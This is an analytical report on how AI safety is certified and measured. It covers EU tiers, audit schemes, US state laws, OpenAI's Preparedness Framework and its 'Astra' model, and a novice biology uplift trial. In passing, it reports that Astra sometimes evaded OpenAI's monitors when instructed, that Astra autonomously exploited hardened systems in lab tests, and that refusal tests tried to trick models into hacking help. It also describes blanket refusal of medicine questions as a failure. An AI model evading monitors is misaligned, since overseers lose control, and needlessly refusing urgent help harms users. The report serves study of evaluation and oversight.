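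Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where half of untrained volunteers can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help. A trial with volunteers could show that a model has reached that tier. The Code also requires a safety margin to account for the limits of the developer's tests. If the developer thinks a more skilled tester might have achieved a success rate ten percentage points higher with the model, it should treat the tier as reached when 40% of volunteers succeed.

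The Code thus requires a testable criterion without specifying one. A developer could set the tier so high that no model will reach it for years. The main protection is that developers must justify their tiers to the EU's AI Office, which receives the full document. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A biologist outside the company who thinks 50% is far too high may therefore be unable to see the developer's reasons for choosing it.

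### ISO/IEC 42001 and BSI's new schemes

Companies can also buy certificates that no law requires. The best known certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for the management systems of organisations that develop or use AI. The standard requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its systems' effects on people, and go through a list of controls, giving a reason for each one it leaves out.

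An auditor can find a company in breach of this standard if, for example, it has no impact assessments or skipped its internal audit. But each company sets its own risk criteria, because the standard has to work for both a bank and a toy maker. The certificate does not include these criteria, so a customer who wants to know how much risk the company tolerates has to ask for them.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, announced three more-specific services on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes each one.

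| Service | What BSI examines | Against what | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment for high-risk biometric AI | Documentation, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data | The EU AI Act, following Annex VII | Help with preparation, until BSI becomes a notified body |
| Performance assessment for large language models | The finished application, including its prompts, filters and company data | Measures such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity | An evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
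| AI risk management assessment | How well the client identifies and controls the risks of one product | The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The performance assessment comes closest to measuring whether a product is safe. For the medicines chatbot, it could count the wrong answers that would still reach patients after filtering. But it is meant to test whether the application performs as intended, so, as under the White House Accord, the result means little if the client has not set a limit on wrong answers.

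The risk management assessment ends in a certificate and a mark, although its criteria set no limit on risk. NIST's framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on how to manage risk. A buyer could easily take the Mark of Trust as the stronger assurance, even though the unmarked performance report contains more information about errors. In research that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

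Biometric Update suggests asking what the certifier assesses, against which requirements, who carries out the assessment, and what the certificate will count for. The second question distinguishes these services most clearly. It would also expose the gap in the first service, which assesses systems against the Act's own wording, including the terms "acceptable" and "appropriate".

### TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical criteria

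The Austrian certifier TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing a catalogue of audit criteria since 2019 with machine learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) explain the reasoning behind it in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a critique of the draft AI Act. They objected that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but defined no testable level of quality.

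They draw a comparison with a knife for cutting vegetables. Its makers trained it on some apples, broccoli and melons, and its buyers find that it squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. A stated purpose such as "cutting vegetables" would not have warned them of these problems. The buyers needed to know how often the knife fails in a household kitchen in Europe, and that this rate might differ in a restaurant.

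Nessler and colleagues want three things before anyone calls a system trustworthy:

- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for testers to draw random samples from it
- minimum performance requirements that come from an analysis of the risks
- a statistical test of those requirements on fresh, independently drawn samples.

The most original proposal is to define a system's domain by describing how one would collect a single random case, since nobody can write down the probability of every situation the system will meet. For software that reads X-rays, the description would cover the type of machine and the patients' positioning and ethnicity. It has to be clear enough that informed outsiders would all understand the domain the same way. A certifier could check this by giving the description to two teams and comparing the samples they collect.

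The definition of the domain can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5 of every 1,000 conversations with adults who ask about their own medicines, but in 8 of every 1,000 with parents who ask about a child's dose. If parents hold a tenth of the conversations, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 in 1,000, and the chatbot fails a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the developer defines the domain as adults asking about their own medicines, the rate is 0.5 in 1,000 and the same chatbot passes. That may be fair, provided the certificate names the domain and the developer keeps parents out.

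The approach also changes how a company uses its risk analysis. In classical risk management, engineers usually treat the likelihood of a failure as a given and work around it. Nessler and colleagues instead have the developer set a limit on how likely each harmful error may be, and tests must then show that the model stays within it. They admit that choosing the limit is delicate because it involves ethical judgments, and they do not explain how to derive a number from a description of the harm.

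Requiring new questions for every test also makes it easier for certifiers to be open, because they can publish the domain and the sampling method without giving developers the answers.

TÜV AUSTRIA published a summary of its certification framework but not the catalogue, so other auditors could not use it directly, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). Schweighofer and colleagues, who include TÜV AUSTRIA staff, have since published an overview of its requirements. The assessment catalogue in the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is public. It requires developers to document their performance measures, set target ranges for them and justify both in light of how critical the task is. Like the AI Act, it lets developers choose the targets, but it states much more explicitly what reasons an assessor should expect.

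Some evidence suggests that the Austrian criteria detect real faults. Schweighofer and colleagues report that TÜV AUSTRIA has audited several AI systems already in use and commonly found test data that had leaked into training, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of checks for changing conditions. This is the certifier's own account, and a count of how many systems failed and why would make it more convincing.

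The early version of the scheme covered low-risk tasks in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Extending it to chatbots requires a random sample of everything people might type, and Sifakis doubted that rigorous testing was possible for such inputs. For a narrow product such as the medicines chatbot, testers can get fairly close to such a sample by drawing on real conversations. A general model has no single domain to sample from because its developer cannot list its uses.

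Nessler and colleagues also go too far when they write that the difference between a trustworthy system and a careless one lies "exclusively" in the precise domain and the statistical test. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to poison a relative will keep rephrasing the question until one version works. A failure rate of one in a million on randomly chosen questions will not stop him if he can find a question that causes a failure. Random testing is the right way to estimate how often ordinary users come to harm, but certifiers need other criteria for misuse.

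### A ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, includes a precise, published measurement. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

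The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is 20/30, or about 0.67. For a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

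Any competent auditor with the same data should calculate the same ratio, 0.67. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, has complied. Federal hiring guidelines use a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and an employer with a low ratio might still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold. It requires the employer to obtain and publish an audit, but sets no criterion for the tool.

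A pass mark could have misjudged employers, because a low ratio can reflect differences in who applied and, with few applicants, can arise by chance. Employers might also have treated a ratio just above the mark, such as 0.81, as proof of fairness and stopped checking for bias. Publishing the ratio without a verdict is reasonable if employers actually publish it, because applicants, journalists and lawyers can then argue about what it means.

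Few employers appear to publish audit reports or transparency notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%).

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool assists human judgment "substantially" enough for the law to apply. When the students found nothing on a company's website, the company might have been ignoring the law, using a tool it considered outside the law, or using no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report does not show whether the company complied. In practice, then, an outsider cannot test even the criterion for employers.

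The same discretion may distort the audits that are published. Nearly all of those the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools are fairly even-handed, but an employer that receives a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to its tool, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may explain the pattern. A law that used the same ratio but clearly defined which tools it covered would have produced much better evidence, even without a pass mark.

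### California's rules for verifiers

California has taken a different approach by regulating the auditors of AI systems. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 adds a smaller group called independent verification organizations, which are auditors the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

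Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, describes a division of labour in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed experts compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom has an interest in the plan's success, but the plan is attractive because elected officials would answer for the level of safety and specialists would do the measuring.

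The enacted law contains only part of this plan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier text in July. That text would have set up a commission with members from business, universities, civil society and labour to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems. The advanced standard would have included criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people affected and the likely harm. "Appropriate" has the same weakness here as in the EU AI Act, but a public body would have had to publish what the word meant and review that meaning every year.

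The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and the two standards. It instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough expertise and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

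The criteria for verifiers will be open to debate, because the agency has to publish them, review them regularly and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The criteria are also testable to a useful degree. For example, a verifier may not accept a fee that depends on the result of its assessment, and a contract with such a clause would show a breach.

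The law does not instruct the agency to write criteria for the AI systems themselves. One verifier might propose to certify the medicines chatbot if it gives at most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, and another if it gives at most 1 in 100. If the agency found both verifiers competent and independent, the developer could choose the more lenient one. Outsiders might eventually notice, because verifiers must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarizes their standards and methods. Verifiers can redact trade secrets and security matters but must describe and justify what they remove. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so a verifier designated in January 2028 would not have to report before 2029.

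The legislature also shifted the focus of ordinary audits under the law from the product toward the company's management. In an earlier version, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law.

The legal value of certification also shrank. Under the first version of the scheme, certification would have given a developer a defence if its system injured someone. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and no developer has to hire a verifier. This rule is better while the criteria remain unwritten, since a court should not defer to a standard that nobody has seen, but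 it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

The decision to regulate verifiers before writing criteria is defensible. Anthropic argued in 2024, in a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, that nobody yet knew exactly which standards AI systems should face and that the way to learn was to build a trial regime. If several verifiers try different metrics on similar products, the state could learn which metrics predict trouble. But it would need to compare the verifiers' results, and the law requires summaries of methods rather than results.

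### The state as author of the standards

California may soon reconsider who sets baseline safety standards for AI. In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency published "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report it wrote with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set these standards rather than companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

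UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes recommendations under which licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature adopts them.

This would close the main gap in SB 813, because a developer could no longer choose its required level of safety by choosing its verifier. Much would still depend on how each verifier tested whether a model met the standard. Suppose the state required that a model give an amateur no substantial help in making a nerve agent. One verifier might put 50 written questions to the model, and another might watch volunteers work with it for a month. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Regulators who see the full findings could spot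 such differences and demand a common method. The public could weigh in on the choice of method only if the state also published the test procedures.

The report deals only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that current state law defines this as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. The definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. Almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to such an event, so a standard would also need a limit on the probability, or on a capability used as a proxy for it. The definition would not cover the medicines chatbot, which might harm thousands of people one at a time. The report's coauthors reply that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will find it easier to test for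 other harms later.

The report also proposes letting officials order a model's immediate shutdown on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court had reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Rudner's argument about serious mistakes gives reasons for both a lower and a higher standard of evidence. Missing a real catastrophe would be far worse than shutting down a safe model for a few days, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. But officials could also abuse a power they can use before court review, and the word "compelling" gives more weight to that concern. The legislature should at least give examples of what would count as compelling.

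Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, as the first state measure to do so. The requirement covers developers who would never volunteer for an audit, but its value depends on the standard the auditor applies. An audit against a limit set by the state can find that a model is too dangerous, whereas an audit against the developer's own safety plan can find only that the developer broke its promises, so a developer that promised little will pass.

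## Danger thresholds set by AI developers

A developer's safety plan usually depends on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. An auditor checking whether the developer kept its promises therefore has to know whether its model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI (2026) also relies on the framework to explain how its practices fit California law and the EU's Code of Practice.

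### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI first identifies a way that severe harm could occur, then describes the capabilities a model would need to make it possible. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

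Next, OpenAI chooses tests. Some run automatically and have an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the level. Others are slower, such as laboratory studies or experts' attempts to misuse the model. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined criminal might find a way around the refusals.

A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges the results. The group also applies "holistic judgment" to the rest of the evidence, so a score above the cut-off does not decide the outcome by itself. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

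OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. At the Critical level, it also promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Some cut-offs are better justified than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes a test for High biology with 156 questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong. OpenAI gave the test to 12 scientists with PhDs and set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. A critic can object that, with only 12 people, the cut-off depends heavily on the two or three best scorers. OpenAI could address this by testing more scientists.

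In one of the tests for Critical biology, the model has to predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein. A perfect prediction would score 1, the cut-off is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the cut-off, and admits that setting it was difficult. Outsiders cannot tell from this explanation why a cut-off of 0.40, which Astra would have reached, would be too low.

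### What the definitions require

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks if it removes the bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

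If a certificate required a model to stay below these levels, evidence could show that the model had exceeded them. Testers can have a model attack a well-protected system in a laboratory and see whether it breaks in. But words such as "reasonably", "many" and "hardened" are imprecise. If a model breaks into three well-protected systems and fails at seven others, it is unclear from the definition whether three counts as "many".

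The boundary between High and Critical is also unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says High includes the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds much like Critical. The levels then differ in how many systems the model can attack, how severe the flaws are and how much help it needs. OpenAI could make the boundary testable by specifying which types of target, and how many of them, a Critical model would have to break.

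Both definitions do better on openness to debate because they are public. OpenAI also gives reasons for its definition, for example that automated hacking may upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A security researcher who thinks a less capable model would already upset that balance can dispute where OpenAI set the threshold.

Anthropic, which rewrote its safety policy in 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. A model reaches its High level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and can reach its Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

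Researchers can test whether a model helps with known weapons by giving people harmless tasks that need the same skills and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. The test still needs a numerical cutoff, because people can disagree about how much help is meaningful. Help with novel weapons is much harder to test. Nobody should ask experts to build a new pathogen to see whether a model helps, so testers rely on proxies such as the protein test. A low score on a proxy is weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold like CB-2 than a trial showing no meaningful help would be that it is below CB-1.

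Real security risks also limit public debate about these thresholds. OpenAI withholds the details of its weapons scenarios from the public because they could help an attacker, though it has shown them to selected outside reviewers. Even without seeing those details, the public can still debate how much help from an AI system is too much.

Anthropic's threshold for research is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The attribution is difficult, which makes the threshold less precise than it looks. Suppose a laboratory makes a year's progress in six months after hiring more people and buying more chips. If the people and chips alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast, AI contributed a factor of 2/1.4, or about 1.4, and the laboratory is below the threshold. If the new staff spent the six months learning the job and the chips arrived late, AI may have contributed the full factor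 of two. A company could find out by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams with and without AI, but few companies would willingly slow down half their teams. Outsiders can debate whether two is the right factor, but they cannot debate a company's estimate of AI's contribution if they have not seen it.

One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, so that progress that would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024 takes four. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and any threshold that requires a sustained change has the same problem. By the time the evidence is complete, the laboratory has been moving at the dangerous speed for months. OpenAI therefore adds an alternative that could be met earlier, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is much vaguer than a fivefold speed-up.

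### Finding a capability and failing to rule it out

Developers can place a model at a given level because they found a dangerous capability or, as a precaution, because they could not rule one out.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned about the risk of bioweapons in June 2025 and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. On an exercise in breaking into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach High for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it "treated as" High for cyberattacks, a phrase that does not establish whether the model had the capability.

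Astra went through both kinds of designation within a month. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, those controls could have started more than three weeks later.

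The two phrases put the burden of proof on different people. If safeguards require a finding, the developer may carry on without them until someone shows that the model is dangerous. If safeguards apply whenever the developer cannot rule the capability out, the developer needs them until someone shows that the model lacks it.

Suppose the tests leave a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Two developers who both demand 95% certainty can reach opposite decisions on this evidence. One applies no safeguards because it requires that certainty that the capability is present, while the other applies them because it requires the same certainty that the capability is absent.

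Rudner's argument about the consequences of mistakes shows how different their values are. Let H now be the harm from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards and B the burden of putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. By the same reasoning as for certificates, safeguards are worth having when the probability p that the model is dangerous is above B / (B + H).

Waiting to add safeguards until the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 95% makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as an unguarded dangerous model. Almost nobody believes that about a model that might help to kill thousands of people. Adding safeguards at 5% makes sense if an unguarded dangerous model is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards, which is much easier to defend.

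OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The safeguards also sometimes stop users from doing legitimate security work.

The precautionary rule also improves the developer's incentives, because poor testing cannot rule out danger and so leaves the safeguards in place. If safeguards were required only when tests found danger, a developer could avoid them by testing poorly.

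OpenAI did not announce what result would have let it rule out the Critical level. Its framework lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below a level if it scores below the indicative thresholds. The framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A score below the cut-off therefore cannot rule out the capability by itself. On another test for Critical biology, predicting how well variants of a virus will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. Whether a clever user could close that gap is a matter of judgment, which would be easier to check with a fixed safety margin, as in the EU's Code of Practice.

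Precaution can also make a label less informative. If a developer treats every new model as High, customers cannot tell which models have the capability and which nobody has tested well. The developer could avoid this by reporting separately in the system card what the testers found and what they could not rule out.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the Critical designation came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra escaped the protected area where a widely used browser runs web pages. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system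 from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours, and in both cases it found the flaws itself.

The automated tests added less evidence than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it discovered during the test.

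An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results do not clearly meet the definition. OpenAI's experts report success against one browser and one operating system, while the first route to Critical requires "many" hardened systems and exploits "of all severity levels". Irregular's successes add to the number of systems, but those systems may not count as hardened. A strict reader could conclude that Astra had not quite reached Critical, but it would be strange to wait for more hardened systems to be compromised before tightening security.

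The more important decision for the public was whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and the criterion for that is much weaker. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the announcement does not specify a minimum refusal rate. OpenAI also monitors users and blocks suspicious work, so a target for all the safeguards together would mean more than a target for refusals alone. Without any published target, "sufficiently" has the same fault as "acceptable" in the EU AI Act.

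OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards for it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. Work on Astra had slowed but not stopped. The framework is public, and both OpenAI and its critics can cite its text. OpenAI can argue that it served the purpose of the promise by setting stricter controls in August and pausing whatever did not meet them. Critics can respond that the promise was meant to prevent the company from writing controls during development for a model it wanted to release.

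### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured their capabilities without that restriction.

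For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions. The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many would complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

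Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval implies a success rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. Nine successes among 153 people are too few to tell whether the model lowers a beginner's chances of success or more than doubles them.

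The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Other results also suggest some benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

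Suppose a regulator decides that help is meaningful if it doubles a novice's chance of success. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both 1, which means no help, and 2, so the trial neither establishes meaningful help nor rules it out. On this evidence, a developer that adds safeguards only after a finding of meaningful help would add none, while one that must rule out the capability before removing safeguards would keep them. The trial is evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold increase, for these models and users.

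A trial that could settle the matter would have to be much larger. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the trial. At 39 sessions each, they would spend almost 100,000 hours in the laboratory. Easier tasks would need fewer people, because more of them would succeed, but would say less about the difficult work that a threshold is about.

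The result also does not cover 2026 models. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A newer model that gets these right might remove the obstacle, or beginners might still fail for lack of hands-on practice. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, since models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks when the trial began. Astra's 48.4% on questions about failed experiments therefore does not measure how much it would help a beginner avoid such failures.

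Timing is also a problem. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. A trial of this kind can inform a release only if the developer starts it long before the release and accepts that it will test an earlier version. Developers will therefore decide on most releases under uncertainty, and whether they treat an uncertain case as above or below the threshold will matter more than how the threshold is worded.

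### One company as author, examiner and judge

OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges its own safeguards. It also earns money from releasing the model. The framework provides for outside testing, but only if OpenAI considers it warranted and "when available and feasible". It also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and determine for itself that the overall risk did not meaningfully rise.

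In its defence, OpenAI publishes the framework and the system cards, and outsiders use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, praises the 2025 version for its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the document commits OpenAI to little, because it rarely specifies how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagrees with the decision to drop the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI said these levels played no part in its decisions, but the post argues that a four-level scale helped people think about how dangerous a model was before it reached High. The rise from 27% to 76% in three months supports this argument, because readers who see only High and Critical get no warning that a model is quickly approaching High.

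Critics can make these points only because OpenAI published the material. The best evidence against the Astra card's designation, Irregular's failures with fully hardened targets, appears in the card itself. OpenAI has also made decisions that cost it money. Most recently, it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

Publication meets only some of Longino's norms, however. The critics have a place to object and a public text to cite, but OpenAI does not have to answer them or reconsider a designation because of either post. Outsiders also cannot repeat the most important test, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the browser and operating system and the details of the attacks while the software's makers repair the flaws. The delay is justified only until the repairs are done, after which OpenAI could publish enough for another laboratory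 to check its verdict. In the meantime, four outside evaluators are to receive access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A shared threshold would address the objection more directly, because no single company would write it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such thresholds around the start of December 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each word 1/8 has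 a perplexity of 8.

A numerical limit on perplexity would be testable in principle but a poor measure of danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

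The proposal is more promising where it asks for the first shared threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI has already published findings that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to. If rival developers agreed on such a test and on the rate of evasion that counts as failure, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether Astra's results were good enough.

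## Turning a criterion into a measurement

Perplexity is easy to calculate but a poor guide to danger, and many safety scores have the same fault to some degree. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The company concludes that a safety claim can be no sounder than the test behind it, and that good tests are hard to build.

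In that post, published on 13 November, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Testers look at whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The user may want something harmful or may ask an innocent question that carries a risk. Anthropic's examples of the second kind include a question about the right dose of a drug.

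The definition fits the medicines chatbot well, but it does not produce a number. To turn "safe" into a figure such as 0.8 dangerous answers in 1,000, testers have to define the harm, choose situations, collect the chatbot's responses, grade them and combine the grades. They then have to compare the result with a cut-off. Two careful teams could choose differently at every step and certify different chatbots.

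### Construct validity

Psychologists use the word construct for a property, such as anxiety, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from evidence such as answers to a questionnaire. Safety is a construct too. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. Repeating a test does not establish construct validity, since two laboratories can get the same score even when that score has little to do with safety.

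A chatbot's refusal rate is reproducible but can be a poor measure of safety. Testers ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about overdoses and count how many it declines to answer. A chatbot that declines every question about medicines would get a perfect score in any laboratory, but it would also refuse to help a mother whose toddler has just swallowed six iron tablets, when it should tell her to get emergency help.

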